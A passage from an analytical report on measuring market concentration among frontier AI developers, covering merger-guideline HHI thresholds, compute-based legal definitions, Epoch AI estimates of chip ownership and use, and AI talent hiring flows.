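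The 2023 merger guidelines still appear to be in force in late 2026. Ferguson's *Merger Guidelines* (2025), a memorandum from the FTC's chairman, told staff that the guidelines would apply until the agencies adopted any revisions. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief gave the same instruction that day, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025). Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a law firm's review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats the guidelines as current. Another law firm's review, Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), describes new merger review procedures at both agencies but mentions no new thresholds.

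The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a recent case leaves their influence there unclear. In December 2025 the FTC cited them in a complaint that called a merger of two construction adhesive brands, Loctite and Liquid Nails, presumptively unlawful. A federal court blocked the deal in August 2026, but the opinion was still under seal when Sheppard Mullin's *FTC’s New Litigation Strategy Sticks* (2026) appeared later that month, so the public could not yet tell how much weight the judge gave to concentration.

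The thresholds apply to competitors' shares of a defined market, usually their shares of sales. The market has to be broad enough that customers would get significantly worse terms if all its suppliers stopped competing with each other. The Justice Department's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration* also allows shares of units sold, users or production capacity where these better reflect competition. Capacity is suitable mainly when products are very similar and a firm could quickly expand its output. An HHI of 0.20 for AI chips might occasionally meet these conditions, but one for research papers or job offers does not, and it would be a mistake to cite the merger guidelines as grounds for calling it "highly concentrated".

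Even when concentration is measured by sales, the result depends on how the market is defined. In the adhesives case, the FTC counted only products sold through shops such as hardware stores. It left out distributors that serve professionals, although it conceded that these distributors carry more brands. An analyst of AI faces a similar choice between, for example, counting all paid access to language models and counting only paid access to the few best ones.

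The guidelines also say the agencies may count the significant competitors instead of using the HHI when there is a gap between those competitors and their smaller rivals, or when shares are hard to measure. Both conditions plausibly hold for frontier AI, so a count may suit it better than the HHI, but the quality of the count depends on the rule for deciding which developers are significant.

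## Which organisations count as frontier developers

Analysts need a list of qualifying developers to calculate shares, indices or simple counts. They can set a minimum amount of training compute, set a maximum distance from the best model, or choose the developers themselves. For frontier AI in 2025 and 2026, these methods produce lists of between two and twelve developers.

### Training-compute thresholds

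Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to define frontier developers, and a developer can estimate this before training starts. They measure it in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as a person or company that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model it deploys, but only large ones must publish a plan for managing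 catastrophic risks. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and applies to models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, according to the July 2026 consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

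Neither text lists the developers it covers. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would make an official count possible. But the Commission did not identify the recipients when the EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions about model safety in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

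The best public substitute is a table by the research group Epoch AI, which in mid-2025 listed 33 models at or above 10²⁵ operations. Twelve developers made them: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. The table omits DeepSeek and Alibaba, although both rank far closer to the leaders than Aramco does.

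The count of twelve is uncertain because few developers disclose their training compute. Epoch AI inferred much of it from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. It put one Alibaba model at 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, an error large enough to move a developer across the EU's threshold. Aramco, Huawei and Inflection qualified with models at 1.1 × 10²⁵ or less. Inflection reported exactly 1.0 × 10²⁵, which meets Epoch AI's test of "at least" 10²⁵ but not the EU's test of "greater than" 10²⁵. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below the threshold but could not rule them out.

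Only xAI, with Grok-3, and more speculatively Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4, had a model in the table estimated to exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI and Google would not have been frontier developers on these figures, which is hard to believe. The table has no numerical estimate for several of their newest models, so two developers should be treated as a minimum.

Both counts are probably much higher by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. At the mid-2025 table's ratio of models to developers, 30 models would mean about eleven developers. That figure is a guess based on a projection, but it seems more accurate than two.

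### Why a fixed threshold admits more developers each year

Developers keep increasing the compute they use for training, so a fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier over time. According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), two models had exceeded 10²³ operations in 2017, and at least 127 had by 2024.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the legal thresholds. Its median estimates for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶, with the number of new models above each threshold rising every year. If the threshold is instead set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year.

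The difference follows from a pattern in past training runs. Each tenfold band of model size, measured by training compute, has received about ten times as much total compute as the band below. Each model in the higher band also takes about ten times as much compute to train, so the two bands contain roughly the same number of models. If each band has 15 new models a year and the largest run grows fourfold a year, or 0.6 of a band, a fixed threshold that starts level with the largest run would capture about 9 new models after one year, 18 after two and 27 after three. A threshold kept one band below the largest run would capture 15 every year.

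A count of developers relative to the largest training run stays stable only while the distribution of training compute does. If the largest run takes half of all training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it takes 5%, up to twenty can. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the frontier, citing newcomers such as Inflection and Mistral. Epoch AI expected the number of models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute to grow by 11% a year, reaching 11 in 2030, but its scenarios ranged from 3 to 56.

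A relative threshold seems better for studying concentration over time. With a fixed threshold, the number of "frontier developers" can rise every year even if nobody gets closer to the leaders. Epoch AI avoids this in its database by calling a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out.

A relative threshold would be awkward in law because a developer's obligations would depend on the size of a rival's training run, which the rival may keep secret. California and the EU instead provide for updates to their definitions. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should change the state's definitions. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold through a delegated act.

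### Distance from the leading model

An analyst can use a capability index to identify frontier developers without knowing their training compute. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, which allows comparison of models released years apart. The analyst takes each developer's best score, finds when any model first reached that score, and counts the developers for whom that date falls within, say, the past six months.

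Measuring how many months a developer is behind the leading score gives unstable results, because that score rises in jumps. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 on 16 April. On the day o3 came out, a developer whose best model scored 142 would have been four months behind, since o1 was the first to pass that score, while a developer at 143 would have been about two weeks behind. Their scores would have differed by only one point, and the 90% confidence interval for o1 alone is almost three points wide.

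Another method converts the gap in points into time using the average rate of progress, 14 points a year since September 2024. By this method, the two developers are 4.3 and 3.5 months behind. The estimates are smoother, but they assume that progress is steady.

The two methods give different results for open-weight developers. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. The four-month lag is within a six-month window, but at 14 points a year the 8-point gap equals almost seven months, which is outside it.

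By November 2026, at least three organisations counted as frontier developers, or four or five if less certain cases are included. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were clearly within six months of each other. Google's best model ranked lowest of the three on Artificial Analysis' index, but it had led that index only weeks before. The developer of the best open-weight model, most likely Moonshot AI or Z.ai, is a fourth if open-weight models still trail the frontier by four months. Meta may be a fifth, because it ranks high in the Arena votes.

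The evidence on the Chinese developers is mixed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), reports that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, announced in July, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, which may have favoured its model. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model in October on a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind the closed models.

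The number of frontier developers depends as much on the width of the window as on the index. According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Over that period, a three-month window would always have excluded every Chinese developer, a six-month window would have included some at certain times and none at others, and a fifteen-month window would always have included at least one. Reporting the count for several windows is probably worthwhile.

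### Lists chosen by hand

Many analysts simply name the developers they consider most important. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* covered five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI believed these had the most compute. It said it would in principle also include developers with less compute but competitive models, such as the leading Chinese ones, but had started with American companies because it knew them better.

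This is a sensible way to begin a research project, but a risky basis for a concentration figure, because it can leave out organisations that little is known about. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which discussed the same five earlier, acknowledges in a footnote that Microsoft's and Amazon's own frontier projects might also have a great deal of compute.

Omitting developers affects some measures of concentration more than others. Epoch AI reports that six leading Chinese firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Adding all six to a list of just those two would quadruple the number of developers but lower OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of revenue only from 100% to about 91%.

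A written rule is easier to check, but it can be just as likely to miss newcomers. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared the research output of companies, starting with 25 that had produced highly cited papers or notable AI systems and removing two that owed their place to a single outlier. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was too new for these publication measures. It did appear in the study's separate ranking by largest training run, where its Claude 2 was close in scale to Google's best model.

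### Parents, subsidiaries and countries

After choosing which organisations to include, an analyst has to decide what counts as part of each one. Google DeepMind is the hardest case. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, far more than OpenAI used. But Google rents much of it to cloud customers or uses it for other products, and DeepMind probably had less than half of Google's total. It is unclear whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, so counting all of Google's compute instead of only DeepMind's could change which organisation ranks first.

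Cottier and colleagues counted DeepMind separately from Google's other AI labs because it had long operated with considerable independence. Its 2023 merger with Google Brain weakened that argument. Counting by lab is still better for measuring how much compute goes into frontier models, though counting by parent company is better for identifying who could redirect that compute.

Counting some developers by the chips they own and others by the chips they use causes double counting. Anthropic rents chips from Google, so a table that lists all the chips Google owns and all the chips Anthropic uses will include some chips twice. The same problem now affects xAI, which has become part of SpaceX and appears in Epoch AI's list as SpaceXAI. In 2026 it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic.

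SB 53's revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which AGORA's text defines as persons that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites therefore helps make its AI business a large frontier developer. Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic would make them affiliates only if the shares gave them control.

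Some analysts go further and group developers by country. Like a merger, this combines developers' shares, so it can never lower the HHI. For example, OpenAI made four of the five models that set records on the ECI from o1-mini in September 2024 to o3-pro in mid-2025, and Google made the other. The HHI for these models is 0.68 by company and 1 by country, since both companies are American. The country figure may interest a government that worries about dependence on the United States, but it doesn't measure competition between OpenAI and Google.

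### Working with unknown shares

Even with a settled list, some shares are usually secret. The limits on the HHI in the eight-developer example, with only the top four shares known, follow from a general formula. Let K be the sum of the squares of the known shares, R the share left over, and c the largest share that any of the remaining developers could have. Then:

K ≤ HHI ≤ K + cR

The upper limit holds because no unknown share s is larger than c, so s² is at most c × s, and the unknown shares add up to R.

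For example, by Epoch AI's tentative estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 0.11 of the world's H100-equivalents, Anthropic 0.06 and xAI 0.04, assuming 16 million were in operation. The squares of these shares add up to 0.017. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab had roughly 0.15 between them, which adds 0.011 to the sum if their shares were equal and up to 0.023 if one had nearly all of it. Everyone else had the remaining 0.64 of the total.

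The HHI is therefore at least 0.03. If no other user had a larger share than OpenAI, the rest would add at most 0.11 × 0.64 = 0.07, so the HHI would be at most 0.11 and the effective number of users would be between 9 and 35. Without that assumption, the HHI could be as high as about 0.45, which is its value if a single organisation had the whole remainder.

If the list contains only the five frontier developers, their shares must add up to 1, and the same estimates give an HHI between 0.22 and 0.31, or an effective number between 3.3 and 4.5. The two ranges do not overlap, so in this example the choice of which developers to count matters more than the missing data.

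## Compute: who owns it and who uses it

Shares of compute are easier to measure than shares of most other things a frontier developer needs, because analysts can convert different chips into a common unit and add them up. But the companies that own the most AI chips are mostly not the ones that train frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, which gives the owners some power over them, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use. Measured concentration therefore depends on whether an analyst assigns compute to its owners or its users.

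### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

There is no public register of who owns AI chips. Epoch AI starts by estimating how many chips the makers sold, using the revenue in their accounts and estimates of average prices. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000.

Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners. It credits Google with all TPUs and Amazon with all Trainium chips, which are the companies' own designs, and credits Huawei's chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and often sells through firms that assemble servers. Nvidia says that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't say how much each one buys.

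Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide Nvidia's data-centre revenue among its customers. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue and Meta for 9.3%. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that total, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was a little over 21%.

Epoch AI used Meta's capital spending to check its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If the share had stayed at its 2024 level of about 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI found this implausible because Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres, so it raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%.

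The last adjustment is for price. Hyperscalers, the very large data-centre owners, probably pay 5% to 10% less for servers than other customers do. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar buys them (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With half the market, they would get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar.

The estimate of the hyperscalers' combined share is probably more reliable than the estimate for any one of them, because Nvidia's own statements limit what the total could be. The estimate of Oracle's share for 2024 depends largely on figures from one research firm.

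### The hyperscalers' 71%

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, with a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's share was around 5 million H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of it in TPUs.

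Other figures are lower, but they don't necessarily contradict the 71%. The five companies own around 60% of Nvidia compute, which excludes TPUs and Trainium. Nvidia chips also make up just over 60% of all AI compute, whoever owns them, so the two figures are easy to confuse. A figure of two-thirds could refer to a date between early 2024 and late 2025, or it could exclude Oracle, which probably owned about 4% of the total.

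The series stops at the end of 2025 because the data for the next quarter were not final when Epoch AI calculated the shares. Google's share could have changed a lot since then, judging by later sales figures. TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But Google may not own all of these, since Broadcom, which supplies them, planned to start selling some to outside customers such as Anthropic.

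The 2025 figures are enough to bound the HHI for ownership. Google's share of 0.25 and Meta's of about 0.115 contribute 0.076. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together held 0.345, which adds 0.040 if their shares were equal and at most 0.072 if none held more than Google. The next-largest owner is probably CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, with about 0.04. If so, all the remaining owners add at most 0.013. The HHI is therefore between 0.12 and 0.16, and the effective number of owners is between 6 and 9.

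### Shares by country

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the four largest American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling. That figure includes only chips they bought through official channels. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Including these would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. At the top of that range, Chinese companies would have owned more compute than Meta.

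Trade statistics give some evidence of large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese companies also rent compute from data centres abroad, and ownership figures include that compute in the cloud company's total.

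The five hyperscalers, SpaceX and CoreWeave together owned about 78% of the total, so American companies had at least that much. These figures do not show where the chips are, because American companies often build data centres in other countries and Epoch AI does not break down ownership by location. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, but the number of buildings is a poor measure of compute because a few of them hold hundreds of thousands of chips each.

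### From gigawatts to chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI made a first estimate of how much compute frontier developers use, regardless of who owns it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 0.6 to 0.7 million. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's frontier AI division, each used perhaps half of their parent company's compute. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, advertising and recommendation systems, image and video generators, scientific work and many other uses.

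OpenAI's figure is among the best supported, because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it used: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this capacity into a number of chips. Because OpenAI mainly used Nvidia chips and rented them on long contracts, the chips it added each year should resemble the mix Nvidia sold about three months earlier, allowing time for installation.

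An H100 draws about 1,275 watts, including its share of the server. Other computing equipment adds about 14%, which brings the total to 1.45 kilowatts. One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws 2.09 kilowatts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly three chips of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for every two Blackwells. This mix averages about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so 1,900 megawatts would be 1.80 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's full model also includes some older, less efficient chips and allows for errors in the inputs. Its median estimate is 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

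Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI's power capacity figure covers only computing equipment. If it also includes cooling and other overheads, OpenAI might have had little more than 1 million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's spending gives a second estimate of its compute. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the year-end rate of spending by the going price per chip-hour gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate based on power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power. The two methods still seem to agree closely enough to rule out a gross error.

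### The other four developers

Some of the evidence on Anthropic's compute comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. About half of this probably powered Trainium2 chips, which provide less compute per megawatt than Blackwells. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's total compute is 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with reports that Anthropic spent only 42% as much on compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Some physical evidence supports the higher figure. A single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic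 rented many other chips elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's figure depends on how Google divides its compute. Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which about 69% were probably running. Google has said about half of its machine learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which gives 1.58 million running H100-equivalents. The 35% and 57% are mostly guesswork, and DeepMind's overall share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

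Meta divides its compute between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI assumes the lab gets about half, based on a few analysts' estimates, and calls this "pretty rough". SpaceXAI's compute is much easier to estimate because nearly all the chips of the company, formerly xAI, were in two large data centres near Memphis.

Epoch AI published these medians and 90% ranges in September in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide.

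| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 0.284 | 0.109 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 0.258 | 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 0.194 | 0.074 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 0.163 | 0.062 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 0.100 | 0.038 |

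"Use" here means that a developer has the chips available, even if some of them are idle.

### Concentration among the five

The squared shares of the five developers add up to an HHI of 0.222, which corresponds to an effective number of 4.5 developers. The Gini coefficient is 0.19, or 0.23 with the correction for small groups. Compute was therefore spread fairly evenly among these five, although OpenAI had almost three times as much as SpaceXAI.

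Only 0.022 of the HHI comes from differences in size. The other 0.200 follows from the decision to count five developers.

Uncertainty in the inputs affects the Gini coefficient more than the HHI. If each developer's compute could fall anywhere within its 90% range, the HHI could range from 0.21 to 0.28 and the Gini coefficient from 0.08 to 0.33. The extremes are unlikely, since they require several estimates to be far off at once.

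Changing the definition of use moves the HHI within roughly the same range. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI probably excludes the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, while its figure for Anthropic includes the equivalent compute at Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's high estimate of the missing compute is 25% of OpenAI's total, and adding it would raise the HHI to 0.233.

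Rental deals can also change the HHI for compute use. If SpaceXAI's lease of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic had been in effect at the end of 2025, that HHI would have been 0.236. The HHI for ownership would not have changed, since SpaceX still owns the chips.

### Concentration in the world

The five developers look much less dominant when their compute is measured as a share of all the AI compute in the world. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in warehouses or awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. The HHI contribution in the table below is the sum of the five developers' squared shares and excludes other users' shares.

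| World total | Combined share of the five | Contribution to the HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.31 | 0.021 |
| 16 million | 0.38 | 0.033 |
| 12 million | 0.51 | 0.058 |

If installation took two quarters, the five labs would have 0.47 of the world's total compute of 12 million, with about 1.26 million at DeepMind and 0.84 million at Meta's lab. If there were no delay, DeepMind and Meta's lab would both have more compute, but the world total would be 20 million and the five labs' share would be 0.36. Across these two cases, the five labs contribute between 0.03 and 0.05 to the HHI. Their share appears to be slightly more than half, contrary to Epoch AI's conclusion in May, when the 12 million total is combined with estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab that assume a delay of only about one quarter.

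The HHI for use, with everyone else's use included, is between 0.03 and 0.10, given a total of 16 million and no other user larger than OpenAI. The May estimates gave almost the same range. Even the top of this range is below the 0.12 to 0.16 for ownership, so AI compute was probably more concentrated among its owners than among its users at the end of 2025.

Frontier development can still be concentrated despite this, because a company that uses its chips to recommend videos is not competing with OpenAI to build the best model, though it could in principle switch its chips to that use or rent them out. The world total is the right denominator for estimating how much more compute the leaders could acquire. Their shares of the five's combined total are more useful for judging how evenly matched they are.

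### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the maximum number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second by the H100's maximum. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3. Chips rarely reach their maximum in practice, and some tasks depend more on memory or on the connections between chips.

Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents greatly reduces China's share. In Epoch AI's sales data for the third quarter of 2024, Huawei's chips and the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls, made up 17% of AI chips sold but 6% of the H100-equivalents. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100.

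Epoch AI has since developed another measure, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. (Inference means running a finished model.) By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the index assumes each agent has already read about 262,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and is processing another 1,000. The size and speed of a chip's memory therefore matter a great deal.

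Blackwell chips accounted for 73% of the world's inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak 8-bit operations, so they averaged about 2.7 times as much inference capacity per H100-equivalent as other chips. Suppose two developers have the same number of H100-equivalents, but one has only Blackwells and the other has an average mix of the remaining chips. Their shares of peak operations are equal, which gives an HHI of 0.50, but their shares of inference capacity are 73% and 27%, which gives an HHI of 0.61.

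OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was probably also larger for serving agents than the table suggests, because Blackwells made up more than half of OpenAI's H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Anthropic relied heavily on Trainium2. Google's share of the world's compute might be less than a quarter by this measure, since most of its compute was in TPUs.

The new index doesn't account for differences in software. When Epoch AI tested it on the model Kimi K3, a GB300 (one of the newest Blackwells) served only about half as many requests as the index predicted.

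Results also vary widely between tests. Nvidia reports that a system of GB300s can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as one of H200s. Measured by peak operations, the advantage is only about 1.7 times. Nvidia has an interest in the larger figure, which is for the most favourable case, but peak operations probably understate the improvement for running agents.

Compute can also be measured by power or spending. Of the combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI had 58% by power, 59% by H100-equivalents and 71% by spending. The first two figures are close largely because Epoch AI calculated one from the other, so neither independently confirms the other.

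### Spending in 2026

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If OpenAI's spending followed that plan and grew steadily, it would have been about $14 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined spending would then have risen from 29% in 2025 to about 42% that quarter.

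The two companies are becoming more equal in size, which lowers the Gini coefficient between them. But if both are growing faster than the world's supply of compute, their combined share of it is rising, and so is their contribution to the HHI.

Spending may overstate this growth because compute has become more expensive. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, or roughly $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. In August 2025, the hourly rate under long-term contracts was $1.30 to $1.60. The Google deal may be unusually expensive, but a developer that paid such prices for all its chips could triple its spending without getting any more compute.

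### How far the leaders' share could rise

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what could happen if they kept growing faster than everyone else. If their share started at 20% and their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would grow by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

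The result follows from a simple formula. If the two companies' compute grows by a factor g each year and the world's by a factor w, a starting share s becomes s(g/w)ᵗ after t years. Small changes in either growth rate make a large difference because the formula compounds them:

| Annual growth of the two | Annual growth of the world | Their share after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 84% |
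| 4× | 3.3× | 52% |
| 3× | 2.6× | 41% |
| 3× | 3× | 20% |
| 4× | 2.6× | Reaches 100% in under four years |

The world's compute has grown 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022, but only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The slower rate may well continue, because Epoch AI finds that the amount of new compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By comparison, OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, though its spending has since grown more slowly than Anthropic's.

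AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected that the world's compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027 and that its use would become concentrated among the leading developers.

If the two companies' combined share rose from 20% to 80%, split equally in both cases, their contribution to the HHI for use would rise sixteenfold, from 0.02 to 0.32.

The illustration leaves out anything that might slow the two companies down. Other customers have long-term contracts for much of the compute the two companies would need to take over. Google, Meta and SpaceX also want more compute for their own labs, though SpaceX has chosen to rent some of what it has to competitors.

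Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's expansion and concludes that financing is unlikely to stop the growth of frontier compute in the near term. Growth will be harder to sustain once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, because their share can then grow only as fast as chip makers and data-centre builders expand the total. Quadrupling the world's total every year would require capital spending on AI to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

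## Talent: where AI workers are hired

Frontier developers also compete for people who know how to train models. An analyst can measure this talent as a stock, the number of researchers each developer employs on a given date, or as a flow, the number it hires over a year. The stock shows which developers can do the most research now, and the flow shows where workers are going, often well before the stock changes much.

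A developer's share of new hires (the flow) can be very different from its share of all researchers employed (the stock). Suppose one developer has 900 researchers, another has 100, and each hires 100 more. Each makes half of the hires, but the larger developer still employs 83% of the researchers. Counts of hires also leave out departures, so a company that constantly replaces its staff can look as if it is growing.

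### A network built from job changes

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how AI workers moved between companies from 2010 to 2022. It uses about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. The study covers the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, with a sample of 23,596 publicly listed companies.

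A job counted as an AI job if its title or description contained at least one of 213 terms, such as "machine learning" or "neural network". When someone's next job was at a different company, this counted as a move between the two companies, with subsidiaries treated as part of their parent. The yearly totals of workers moving from each company to each other company form two networks, an AI network for moves out of AI jobs and a non-AI network for all other moves.

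A company's in-strength is the number of workers it gained through one of these networks in a year. If it hired three AI workers from one company and two from another, its AI in-strength is five.

The Gini coefficient of AI in-strength, the number of AI workers moving to each company, rose from 0.602 in 2010 to 0.785 in 2022. The top tenth of hiring companies hired 55.8% of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Li and colleagues describe this as growing concentration, but both figures measure inequality among companies.

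Hiring for other jobs was more unequal throughout, with a Gini coefficient near 0.885 and about 83% of workers going to the top tenth. AI hiring was therefore becoming more like other hiring. By 2022 the Gini coefficients in the United States were quite close, at 0.812 for AI and 0.872 for other jobs.

### Whether past hiring attracts more

Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly a company's past hiring predicts its future hiring, a pattern known as preferential attachment. In their model, a company's chance of making the next hire is proportional to k^α, where k is the number of workers it has hired since 2010. If α is 1, a company with ten times as many past hires is ten times as likely to make the next one, so its relative lead stays the same on average. If α is above 1, the lead tends to widen.

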